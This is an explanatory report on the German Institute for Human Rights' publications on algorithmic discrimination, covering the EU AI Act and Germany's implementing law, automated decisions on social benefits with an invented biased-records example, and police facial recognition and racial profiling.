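# The German Institute for Human Rights on algorithms, AI and discrimination

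## The institute, its powers and its place under the EU AI Act

The German Institute for Human Rights (Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte) is Germany's national human rights institution. The state funds it but does not direct it, and it promotes human rights and monitors how well the state respects them. Most of its work concerns subjects such as disability, children's rights, racism and human trafficking. Since 2021 it has also published on algorithmic decision systems, which are software that analyses data and makes, proposes or shapes a decision, using fixed rules or rules learned from data. This small part of its work deals mainly with public authorities that use such software on people, for instance to grant benefits or identify suspects, and with how far German law protects those people from discrimination.

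The institute's findings are not legally binding. One article of the EU's AI Act could give it a legal right to see an AI system's documentation, but only if Germany has designated it to hold that right.

### Mandate and limits

The institute's legal basis is the DIMR Act of 2015 (DIMR is the institute's German abbreviation), which defines its status, tasks and funding. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *National courts and other non-judicial bodies*, a description that Germany supplied and last updated in December 2021, the institute is a non-profit association. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, funds it, with outside money for individual projects.

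The German Institute for Human Rights holds A-status, the highest grade under the Paris Principles, which are the UN's standards for the independence and mandate of national human rights institutions. Its *Parallel Report* (2023) also lists its special mandates. The institute monitors how Germany applies the UN conventions on the rights of persons with disabilities and on the rights of the child, and serves as national rapporteur under two Council of Europe conventions, on violence against women and on human trafficking. It is also the German focal point of FRANET, the research network of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

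The institute does research, education and policy advice, and reports to the UN. Its UN work includes parallel reports, which it sends to treaty committees alongside the government's own so that the committees do not have to rely on the government's account. The institute does not decide complaints, and it cannot fine an authority or order it to switch a system off. It is also not tasked with handling requests from individuals, although it tries to point people to advice services.

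In its 2023 report, the institute complains that Germany has not fully carried out several earlier recommendations of the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. For example, German laws and statistics still use the term "migration background", which the institute considers unsuitable for describing racism. The institute cannot itself oblige Germany to track the recommendations, so it asks the committee to press for a mechanism that would.

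The institute is separate from the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency (Antidiskriminierungsstelle des Bundes), though readers often confuse the two. The agency is based at the federal family ministry, and its tasks come from the General Equal Treatment Act of 2006 (AGG), Germany's main anti-discrimination law for employment and parts of private dealings. People who believe they have suffered discrimination because of ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability, age or sexual identity can contact the agency directly. It advises them and helps them seek an amicable settlement if they wish. It also commissions studies and reports to the Bundestag. Unlike the institute, the agency deals with individual cases, but the European e-Justice Portal lists no power for it to decide a case or impose a fine either. Of the federal bodies described there, only the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection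 has real investigative powers over automated decisions. The commissioner handles complaints, carries out inspections and enforces data protection law, but can help only where the complaint is about personal data.

### The publications

Öktem's short paper for the institute, *Algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme* (2021), surveys how UN human rights bodies have judged the use of AI and what duties follow for states. She uses this survey to draw up standards for public authorities. The first is a human rights impact assessment, a check before and during use of how a system affects people's rights.

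The institute submitted its parallel report of October 2023 to the UN anti-racism committee when the committee examined Germany. None of the report's headings concerns AI, but it is relevant here because the institute calls in it for a reform of the AGG and devotes a chapter to racial discrimination by law enforcement agencies.

In 2025 the institute published an analysis of police use of facial recognition. Facial recognition is a form of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, live or afterwards.

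### Direct and indirect discrimination

All three rest on the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. An employer discriminates directly if its hiring software deducts points because an applicant is a woman.

Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral rule puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Suppose a landlord's software scores prospective tenants by their current postcode, and most people in the low-scoring postcodes belong to an ethnic minority. If the landlord cannot justify the rule, its effect on that minority is discrimination, even though nobody entered the applicants' ethnic origin. The postcode is a proxy, a seemingly neutral data point that stands in for a protected characteristic.

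Access to documents matters so much because of proxies. Öktem points out that a system which learns from data can develop proxies itself, so a list of permitted inputs proves little, and someone has to examine the data sets and what the system does with them. The people affected are poorly placed to do this because they often do not learn that software was involved, and even when they do, she writes, they can almost never see the basis of the decision.

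### The AI Act's risk classes

The AI Act (EU Regulation 2024/1689) ties duties to risk. In its implementing bill to the Bundestag, the German government describes bans on certain practices, special requirements for high-risk systems and transparency rules for certain others. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU safety law already covers (Annex I), or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. Those purposes include biometrics, education, employment, access to essential public services, law enforcement and border management. Nearly everything the institute has written about is either banned outright or falls under Annex III. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and synthetic media, among other things, and general-purpose models have separate rules. Most other software faces few specific duties.

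The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for products. A high-risk system already on the market or in use before those dates is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. If the system is meant for public authorities, however, its providers (who develop it or have it developed) and deployers (who use it) must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office or police force already running such software can therefore have almost four more years to comply.

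One change in the same amendment should make proxies easier to find. Showing that a postcode stands in for ethnic origin is hard without data on ethnic origin, which data protection law strictly protects. Until July, the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Deployers, and providers of other systems, may now do so too, but only where strictly necessary and with the same safeguards. In explaining the change, the European Union gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias can exclude certain groups from public services.

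### Article 77, step by step

Article 77 is the most important provision for bodies that protect fundamental rights. It began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act, just after the July amendment rewrote its first paragraph.

The right belongs to national authorities or public bodies that supervise or enforce Union law protecting fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. They may request any information or documentation created or kept under the AI Act if they need it for their mandate and stay within their jurisdiction. The original text covered only the high-risk systems in Annex III. The new first paragraph omits that limit, so on its face the right now also covers documents about other systems.

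The procedure for requests has also changed. Under the original text, a body made its request and only had to inform the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act. It must now send the request to that authority, which must grant access and, if it does not hold the documents, obtain them from the provider or deployer without delay. The European Union presents this as closer cooperation and stresses that bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question deployers directly. This helps a data protection commissioner, but a body without such powers now depends on how diligently the regulator acts.

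If the documents are not enough to establish whether a system has infringed fundamental rights law, the body can make a reasoned request for a technical test. It can still do so only for high-risk systems. The market surveillance authority organises the test within a reasonable time and must closely involve the requesting body.

What the body may do with a test result depends almost entirely on the powers it already had. Article 77 adds no power to fine anyone or ban a system, and the Act's general rules require the body to keep what it obtains confidential. An equality body with a right to sue could build a case on the result. A body that only advises could use it to inform its advice, within confidentiality limits, and could pass its findings to the market surveillance authority, which can act on them. The body and the authority must assist each other and exchange information.

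There may be few documents to request for now. The right covers documents that exist because of the AI Act, and the EU has postponed the duties to produce the most useful ones, such as the technical documentation and the fundamental rights impact assessment, to December 2027.

### Has Germany named the institute?

Member states had to publish their lists of Article 77 bodies by 2 November 2024. In May 2025 Euronews (2025) reported, based on Commission data, that Italy and Hungary had failed to do so. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries implement the Act, counted 20 German authorities on the Commission's consolidated list in June 2026. It does not name them, and the German implementing law refers to Article 77 bodies without listing them, so neither source shows whether the German Institute for Human Rights is among the 20.

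The institute's status under Article 77 remains open, as the article's wording does not settle it either. The institute has a statutory mandate and monitors human rights, which could be called supervision. But its monitoring mandates come from UN conventions rather than Union law, it enforces nothing, and as an association it does not clearly fit the term "public body". Other governments' lists vary too much to be a guide. Latvia has listed only its ombudsman and Hungary only its data protection authority, while Belgium and Spain have 20 entries each.

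### The German implementing law

Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for notifying the Commission of its market surveillance authorities under the AI Act, and consumer groups and regulators urged the government to act (Kroet, 2025). The Bundestag passed the implementing law on 11 June 2026. On 10 July the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, decided not to call the mediation committee (Bundesrat, 2026), so the law went through without a formal vote of consent. It took effect on 29 July.

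The core of Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), is the KI-MIG, the act on market surveillance and the promotion of innovation in AI. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, becomes the default market surveillance authority. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in the financial business of the firms it oversees, and existing product regulators remain responsible for the products they already cover.

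The KI-MIG creates a separate chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur for the most sensitive uses of AI: law enforcement, migration and borders, and justice and democratic processes. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents. In this role they may take no instructions from anyone, and they report to the Bundestag every year. The chamber can examine the systems police use for remote biometric identification, live or afterwards, but it does not review whether the order for a particular use met the legal requirements or how the police used the system in that case.

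The chamber also does not cover authorities of the Länder, the 16 federal states. Where they use AI, the authority designated by state law supervises it. Most German police officers work for a Land, so most police AI will fall outside the chamber's remit. A committee recommendation to the Bundesrat (2026) criticised the federal arrangement for covering only federal use and leaving the Länder to regulate the far larger field. It called for the mediation committee to be convened and the law fundamentally revised, but the plenary did not follow it.

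Tax is another special case. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal finance authority is breaking the AI Act in its tax work, it may use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two do not agree within the time set, the matter passes to the ministry, so the supervision does not seem independent.

Under the KI-MIG, fundamental rights bodies mostly receive information. Anyone can complain about a breach of the AI Act to a central office at the Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards the complaint to an Article 77 body if it also falls within that body's remit. This arrangement would suit the institute less well than an agency that takes individual cases. Regulators and Article 77 bodies must also tell each other about planned measures that affect the other's responsibilities. The law names the data protection authorities, the cybersecurity regulator and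 the Federal Cartel Office as further authorities to involve, but not the institute or the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency.

The sanctions are weakest on the matters that most concern the institute. Deployers risk a fine of up to €50,000 if they fail to carry out a required fundamental rights impact assessment or, in areas such as employment or essential services, fail to give an affected person the explanation that the AI Act requires. But the regulators cannot fine public bodies at all, even for using a banned system. They can still order an authority to correct or stop what it is doing, but they must first hear the body that oversees it. They may skip this step in urgent cases unless the authority is a law enforcement agency.

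Outsiders have few ways of finding out which systems the state uses. In a statement to the Bundestag in March, Sombetzki (2026) criticised the bill for not setting up a national transparency register showing where and when the state uses AI and how it safeguards fundamental rights when it does. The final law creates only one register, which covers AI in critical infrastructure and is closed to the public.

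## Automated decisions in public administration and social benefits

Rosa Öktem set out the institute's general position on software in public administration in an eight-page paper in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. She refers to social benefits several times.

### How much the software decides

Öktem uses a scale from the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that reported to the federal government in 2019, to describe how much of a decision software takes over. A decision is algorithm-based if a human makes it using information that software has calculated, as when a caseworker looks at a computed household income before ruling on a claim. It is algorithm-driven if a human formally makes it but the software's output leaves little real choice. For example, a caseworker with forty other files waiting might have to justify in writing every approval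 that goes against a warning on the screen. A decision is algorithm-determined if it takes effect without any human deciding the individual case.

Whether a decision is algorithm-based or algorithm-driven depends, by definition, on how much discretion the human actually has. That discretion depends on workload, instructions and whether superiors back a caseworker who overrules the software, so the same program could produce algorithm-based decisions in one office and algorithm-driven ones in another.

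According to Öktem, such software raises a human rights issue when it processes personal data and uses it to decide, for example, who receives a state benefit. She includes predictions, because a forecast that someone will not pay a bill can largely determine whether they get a loan. Her examples of software that does not raise a human rights issue are a system that processes climate data and one that picks faulty parts off a conveyor belt, which affects people at most through lost jobs.

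The reference to personal data seems too narrow. A benefits office could use district statistics alone to decide where to send inspectors. At that step it processes no data about any identifiable person, yet people in the chosen districts face more inspections. The better test is whether a system affects people's rights, and the personal data criterion adds little to it.

### Where the discrimination comes from

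Öktem grants that these systems can serve human rights. They can support the right to health by assisting radiologists, and decisions based on objective criteria can counteract discrimination. UN bodies regularly urge states to collect meaningful data, and machine-learning software can find connections in such data that nobody was looking for. A university could use this software to identify students likely to drop out and offer them help.

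She attributes the many bad examples to how the systems work. They learn from records of what people did in the past, without the social context, and so they also learn people's prejudices. If an employer mostly hired men, software trained on its old applications may rate men as better candidates. Learning systems also pick up correlations with no causal basis. Suppose that one year, by chance, claims that arrive at night contain more errors. The system may keep treating night-time claimants as suspect. If shift workers from one minority file most of those claims, the time of day becomes a proxy for ethnic origin.

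The more of its own rules a system generates, the harder it is to reconstruct a decision and determine who is responsible for it. Öktem is right to treat this as a separate problem from bias, because a perfectly fair system could still leave a claimant with nothing to appeal against.

### What a benefits office owes claimants

Under human rights law, a state must respect, protect and fulfil rights. The duty to respect means that a benefits office using automated decision software must not discriminate or intrude disproportionately on privacy. The duty to protect means that the state must also keep third parties from discriminating, by regulating, for example, a private company that builds the office's software or an employer that screens the same claimant's job application. The duty to fulfil means that the state must make it possible for people to exercise their rights. An office could meet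 this duty by using its data to find households that are entitled to support but have never applied.

The treaties contain no special digital rights. Öktem applies them to software by interpreting them in light of current conditions, and cites the UN Human Rights Council, which has affirmed that states must uphold human rights in the digital sphere too. Her main source on welfare is a 2019 report by Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who warned of a "digital welfare state dystopia". By her summary, Alston used examples from all regions of the world to show how software for administering benefits had reproduced and deepened discrimination. He feared that governments seeking savings would turn citizens from holders of rights into applicants processed by machines. He recommended that states check data sets against human rights standards, make the systems understandable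 to the public and the people affected, and take full account of the less well-off when running welfare. He also thought technology could raise living standards for disadvantaged people.

The other UN material is broader. The General Assembly called on companies to respect privacy and other rights when they design and run such systems. The special rapporteur on freedom of expression asked states in 2018 to carry out human rights impact assessments before using the systems, and the rapporteur on privacy joined that call in 2021. In 2020 the UN anti-racism committee dealt with predictive policing in its General Recommendation No. 36 on racial profiling.

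### The six elements

From these documents Öktem derives six elements of a human rights-based approach.

1. **Impact assessment.** An authority examines the likely effects on human rights before it decides to commission or use a system, and again at regular intervals during use. It assesses itself and lets outsiders assess it. It can start with a pilot project under an independent and diverse body.
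2. **Excluding discrimination risks.** The assessment covers the data sets and asks whether they favour one group and whether the system develops discriminatory proxies as it learns.
3. **Participation.** Future users and the people affected have a say during development, procurement and use.
4. **Transparency.** People learn that a system exists, what it is for, how it works in outline, where humans are involved and what it means for their own case. Authorities need not publish the code, which few people could read and which the law may protect. Experts, however, must be able to trace how the system reaches its decisions.
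5. **Access to justice.** People can challenge a decision quickly and effectively, and a person or legal entity is responsible for it from the start.
6. **Regulation.** The state binds companies to the same standards and has independent authorities check the systems. If a check reveals a high risk of discrimination, the authority should do without the system.

She concludes that states may have to rule out such systems altogether in some areas, and she welcomes the "unacceptable risk" category in the Commission's draft as a first step.

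She bases nearly all of this list on two UN documents, the 2018 free expression report and the committee's recommendation on police profiling. She cites Alston's report for none of the six elements, so the extension from speech and policing to a benefits office is largely her own. It is sound for biased data, which does the same damage in both settings. But no element addresses Alston's fear that machines will simply process claimants, or gives a claimant the right to speak to a human official. Neither of the two main documents binds Germany, although the committee interprets a treaty that does.

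### An invented example

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims, 200 from migrants and 800 from others. In each group, 5% of claims contain errors. In the past, staff checked a random half of the migrants' claims but only a random tenth of the rest, and they found every error in the claims they checked. The office now trains a system on these records to predict which claims contain errors.

| | Migrants | Others |
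|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200 | 800 |
| Claims with errors | 10 | 40 |
| Claims checked | 100 | 80 |
| Errors found | 5 | 4 |
| Errors found per claim on file | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors found per claim checked | 5% | 5% |

If the records count every unchecked claim as correct, the error rate in the system's data is 2.5% among migrants and 0.5% among the others. Migrants then appear to have five times the risk of error, although the true error rates are equal. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of claims checked, so the whole difference comes from checking 50% of migrants' claims but only 10% of the others'.

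The mistake then sustains itself. If the office spreads its next 180 checks in proportion to the predicted risk, it will again check half of the migrants' claims and a tenth of the others, and the new records will seem to confirm the old ones. If it works down the list from the highest score, it will check only migrants' claims, and the recorded error rate for everyone else will drop to zero. Targeting migrants doesn't help the office find more errors, because with a true error rate of 5% in both groups, 180 checks turn up about nine errors however it distributes them.

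Of the six elements, the one on excluding discrimination risks would reveal the problem, provided that somebody asks how the records were produced. Öktem's question, whether the data favour one group, is relevant but a little too loose, because every entry in these records about a checked claim is accurate. The decisive step is to divide by the number of claims checked, and the impact assessment is an occasion to do this. An ordinary accuracy test would not help, since the office would test the system on records with the same flaw. Deleting the field that marks migrants would not be enough either, because a postcode or the language of the form could take its place.

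The other elements help less. Participation might raise suspicion if migrant associations report constant checks. Transparency would help an expert with access to the data, but a claimant who learns only that the system scored her claim as risky cannot see the pattern and would struggle to prove it in court. An independent regulator could find the pattern, but probably years later.

### What the paper leaves open

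If the true error rates in the example had been 5% and 6%, Öktem's elements would not settle whether the office may check one group more often, or by how much, because she gives no thresholds. She calls for independent supervisory authorities, new or existing, but does not name a German one, and she examines no German system in detail. She finds that states and companies analyse the effects on human rights too little beforehand, if at all. This is plausible, but she offers no survey to support it.

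Öktem wrote in 2021 that AI which thinks and acts like a human did not exist and would not in the foreseeable future. That remark now sounds dated, but her argument does not depend on it. The argument applies to any software that influences decisions about people, even a simple scoring formula.

### What the law now requires

Two German provisions govern fully automated administrative acts, the formal decisions by which an authority grants or refuses something. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) allows them only if a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Social benefits, the field Alston warned about, come under the more permissive section 31a of Book X of the Social Code (SGB X). It requires no separate permission and does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. An authority may automate the whole decision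 unless there is reason for an official to handle the case, and it must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss.

Both provisions apply only to algorithm-determined decisions. They do not cover the risk score in the example, because selecting a claim for a check is not an administrative act. The AGG is of little use here either, since it largely excludes what the state does as a public authority.

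The AI Act should cover the score, because its high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Providers can claim an exemption for systems that do only preparatory work and pose no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as a score for each claimant does. Software that merely carries out rules written by humans generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. Öktem includes such software, which makes sense because a badly written rule can harm as many claimants as a badly trained model.

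Article 27 of the AI Act comes closest to her impact assessment. Before first using a high-risk system, an authority must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect and what harm could result. It must also set out how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The authority must report the result to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

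Öktem asks for more than this. She wants outside assessment, whereas under Article 27 the authority assesses itself. The provider of benefits software also checks itself, because Article 43, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), involves no outside testing body in the conformity assessment of Annex III systems, except for some biometric ones. The Commission may change this later. The Act recommends involving affected groups only in a recital, which is not binding. Article 27 also does not oblige an authority to give up a system that does badly in the assessment.

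The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), reduced the work required for the assessment. An authority may now refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it, and the Commission's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire. This avoids duplication, but a data protection assessment will not necessarily reveal that an authority checks one group five times as often as another.

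The Act is more specific than Öktem about biased data. It requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, especially "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as in the example's loop. The benefits office may now process data on ethnic origin to find such bias, but this permission does not require it to look.

Like the other Annex III duties, Article 27 assessments become mandatory in December 2027, or in August 2030 for systems that authorities already use before December 2027. The later date may also help offices that adopt a system afterwards, because the European Union determines whether a system is already in use by its type and model. If one office uses a product before December 2027, a second office could apparently introduce the same product unchanged in 2028 and still wait until 2030.

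The missing thresholds would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the technical standards meant to spell out the high-risk requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management.

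It also matters who reads the assessments. Researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin, criticised the draft of the German implementing law for not settling this (Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues 2025, *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*). By default the task would fall to the Bundesnetzagentur, where they wanted a department with expertise in fundamental rights. They also doubted that the constitution allows a federal agency to supervise authorities of the Länder, which run most of the fields in Annex III, such as schools and universities. Under the law as passed (KI-MIG), state law designates the supervisor for those authorities, so scrutiny of a municipal benefits office may be stricter in one Land than in another.

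The Council of Europe's Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and AI is closer to Öktem's approach than either German law or the AI Act. Germany belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, but the recommendation does not bind member states. Its explanatory memorandum, *Begründung zur Empfehlung CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), treats discrimination by proxy as a separate concept. It also calls for attention to people affected by overlapping grounds of discrimination, which Öktem's elements do not mention. For example, migrant women can be checked far more often even when check rates look equal for migrants overall and for women overall.

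The Council of Europe included guidance on social and political change because a study it relied on found that technical solutions alone are not enough to combat discrimination. In the invented office, for example, dividing by the right number corrects the statistics, but somebody had decided to check half of all migrants' claims long before there was any software.

### The dispute over a public register

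Öktem wants people to know that a system exists and what it does. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, wants Germany to do this through a compulsory public register of the AI that authorities use. Sombetzki (2025) argued for the register in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* in October 2025, when the German law implementing the AI Act was still a ministry draft. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on high-risk AI. She thinks individuals are extremely unlikely to use this right effectively without practical help, because they can hardly tell when such a decision affects them.

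This argument will weaken once the high-risk duties apply, because authorities will then have to tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make a decision about them. The argument will still hold for systems outside the high-risk list and, until 2030, for many that are already running.

The EU is planning a database of high-risk systems, but Sombetzki (2026), in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, told the Bundestag in March that it would cover only a few of the systems in use and contain little about each. The criticism that it would contain little is partly unfair, because public authorities will have to enter a summary of their Article 27 findings. But the July amendment shortened the entries for systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk rules. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the exemption justified or list the countries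 where they have marketed the system. They must still document their reasoning, but they only have to show it to authorities that ask.

The digital ministry runs a "marketplace of AI opportunities", in which federal bodies can present their AI applications. Sombetzki objects that voluntary entries will always have gaps. She wants authorities to state what problem a system is meant to solve, how it affects fundamental rights and the environment, and who is responsible for it. The Netherlands has a national register, and she sees nothing in EU law to stop Germany from doing the same. She concedes that the constitutional right to freedom of information does not oblige the state to publish anything unprompted, and bases her case on democratic accountability instead.

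German federalism is a bigger obstacle. As Sombetzki acknowledges, the federation cannot currently set up a joint register with the Länder. It can make rules for their authorities only where they carry out federal law. Because most German benefits law is federal, a federal register could probably include many local benefits offices, but it could not cover a school that uses AI under state law.

Arguments against more duties come mainly from the wider debate on the AI Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real". The European Union justified these changes partly by saying that compliance had been more burdensome than expected, though it also called registration crucial for public accountability. Neither objection directly concerns a German register,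 which would place its main duty on authorities. Sombetzki expects such a register to save them money by replacing overlapping databases and preventing duplicate development.

The objection about burden is stronger against Öktem's long list of required details than against a register itself. A short entry with a system's name, purpose, responsible office and assessment summary would meet much of her demand at far lower cost. Neither Sombetzki nor Raposo estimates what an entry would cost an authority, and the Dutch experience would be the obvious place to look for a figure.

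## Police facial recognition

The institute published its main text on police facial recognition in 2025, the year the federal interior ministry drafted powers for the police to search the internet for faces. In the 43-page *Polizeiliche Gesichtserkennung*, Töpfer and Kleemann (2025) start from the premise that police use of the technology carries risks for fundamental and human rights. They set out which constitutional, human rights and European rules lawmakers must observe if they regulate it by statute. Under this approach, a narrow police power could be allowed, but it is equally possible to conclude that no statute could justify a certain use.

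### From a photograph to a suspect

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates, but these are rarely identical because light, angle and age change how the face looks. The software therefore calculates how similar two templates are, and someone must set the threshold above which it reports a match. Lowering the threshold makes the software miss fewer of the people it should find, but it also produces more false matches with strangers.

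*Gesichtserkennung* (2021), a study by the Bavarian research institute bidt, distinguishes verification, which compares one face with one template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, from identification, which compares one face with many. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) distinguishes voluntary use on a person's own device from comparison with collections such as those of the police.

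False matches become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. If the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, verification would almost never let in a stranger, but a search through five million templates would turn up about five wrong people.

The police can run facial recognition searches live or retrospectively. In a live search, the system compares the faces of everyone passing a camera with those on a watchlist, as in a pilot at Berlin's Südkreuz station. In a retrospective search, officers work from existing images, as they did with video recordings after the G20 riots in Hamburg. *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector* treats these as the two main German examples.

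A retrospective search usually produces a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and an officer then decides whether any of them is the person in the picture. This is difficult because the software selects even the wrong candidates for their resemblance to the suspect, and the right person may not be in the database.

### An invented example: 100,000 passers-by

Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station with live facial recognition, and 10 of them are on the watchlist. Suppose also that the system detects 80% of the people on the watchlist and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. It then finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 99,990. Of about 108 alarms, 8 are correct, or about 7%.

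Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms here because it applies to almost the whole crowd, while the detection rate applies to only ten people. A stricter threshold would help. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 60%, the police would get 6 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 38% would be correct, but they would miss four wanted people instead of two. Whoever sets the threshold makes a political decision about how many innocent people the police may stop for each wanted person they find.

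An average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 20,000 of the innocent passers-by belong to a minority whose faces the software confuses more often, perhaps because its developers trained it on too few such faces.

| | Minority | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passers-by who are not wanted | 20,000 | 79,990 | 99,990 |
| False alarm rate | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| False alarms | 60 | 40 | 100 |

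The overall false alarm rate is still 0.1%, but the minority makes up a fifth of the crowd and receives 60% of the false alarms. Its members are six times as likely as the rest of the crowd to be wrongly stopped. The police apply the same threshold to everyone, so this would be indirect discrimination unless they could justify it.

### Who is in the German database

Even with equal error rates, facial recognition could discriminate if one group made up most of the database. More than half of the 5.4 million people in INPOL, the German police's shared information system, are current or rejected asylum seekers, according to *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026). The others are there because the police once suspected them of an offence and recorded their details.

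If an officer searches this database for an unknown shoplifter, and every innocent person in it is equally likely to be falsely matched, more than half of the false matches will be asylum seekers or rejected applicants, though they are a small minority of the population. A German citizen whom the police have never recorded cannot be matched, whether innocent or guilty. The correct matches are therefore skewed too, because the system can only identify shoplifters who are already in the database. Better software would reduce the number of false matches but would not correct the skew in the correct ones.

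In 2025 the Federal Police, who mainly guard borders, railways and airports, obtained 5,328 hits. About one search in six produced a hit, which implies some 32,000 searches, though these may include repeated searches with the same image or several from one video. Criminal investigation departments recorded 1,833 hits, only slightly more than before. A search can fail without any error if the person is not in the database, and a hit does not prove that the officer identified the right person. The figures therefore show how much the police use the system, but not how often it makes mistakes or whom they affect.

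Perhaps the Federal Police lead because they use the system mainly for migration control at Germany's internal borders. If so, the results also depend on whom officers choose to stop and photograph.

### The institute on racial profiling

The German Institute for Human Rights discusses that choice in the law enforcement chapter of its 2023 parallel report. The chapter analyses officers' judgement rather than data-driven policing. It focuses on section 22(1a) of the Federal Police Act as it then stood, which let officers stop and question anyone on trains and in stations and airports to prevent illegal entry. Officers needed only to assume, from border police experience or knowledge of the situation, that people used the place to enter illegally. In practice, they made these checks even at stations far from any border.

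The UN anti-racism committee criticised this power in 2015, after the German delegation told it that officers relied on factors such as a feel for the situation and a person's appearance. The institute goes further and criticises the provision itself, arguing that having officers pick out possible illegal entrants on sight implies that they can see a person's residence status, and so encourages them to go by skin colour.

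The German government says a check counts as racial profiling only if appearance is the only or predominant criterion. The institute relies on rulings by the higher administrative courts of Rhineland-Palatinate and North Rhine-Westphalia that it is enough for appearance to be one supporting criterion among several. The UN committee's definition covers police who rely on such criteria "to any degree". The institute's reading is more convincing, because under the government's test an officer could escape the ban by adding another reason, such as the size of someone's luggage.

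The same argument largely applies to facial recognition. If officers choose whom to photograph partly by skin colour, even a flawless system will produce most of its hits among the people they chose. Those hits can then seem to justify more such stops, much as the benefits office's flawed records justified more checks on migrants. The institute also points out that the Federal Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights oblige lawmakers to protect people from discriminatory effects, regardless of a law's wording or an officer's motives. This obligation would also apply to a neutrally worded statute on facial recognition.

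It can also be hard to get a complaint about a racist check investigated independently. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Basu v. Germany* that the police hierarchy's own investigation of such a complaint against Federal Police officers was not independent. By the institute's count, six Länder had police commissioners outside the police and interior ministries in 2023. These commissioners could mediate and refer cases to prosecutors, but could not impose sanctions.

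### What the AI Act allows

The AI Act treats live and retrospective searches very differently. Since February 2025 it has banned the police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
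- to locate or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in urgent cases the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. The Act itself gives the police no power to run these searches, so a member state that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own law, which may be stricter than the Act.

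Retrospective identification is allowed but classed as high-risk. Under Article 26, the police may not run untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a particular missing person. When they search for a suspect or convicted person, they need approval within 48 hours from a court or another authority whose decisions are binding. They don't need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exception looks large, because the police use their databases mostly to put names to unknown faces.

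Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt the police from this in national law if they consider the requirement disproportionate. A second officer would offer some protection against lookalikes if they did not know the first officer's decision.

The rules on retrospective searches are among the postponed high-risk duties, so they don't yet apply to a current case from Ulm. *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* (Rochel, 2026) reports that an officer investigating pro-Palestinian activists allegedly also used facial recognition to identify uninvolved people at a demonstration. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a non-profit that brings fundamental rights cases, considers this unlawful and accuses the police of a fishing expedition. If the allegation is true, this is the kind of conduct the ban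 on untargeted searches is meant to prevent, but for now the legal argument against it has to rest on German law and EU data protection rules.

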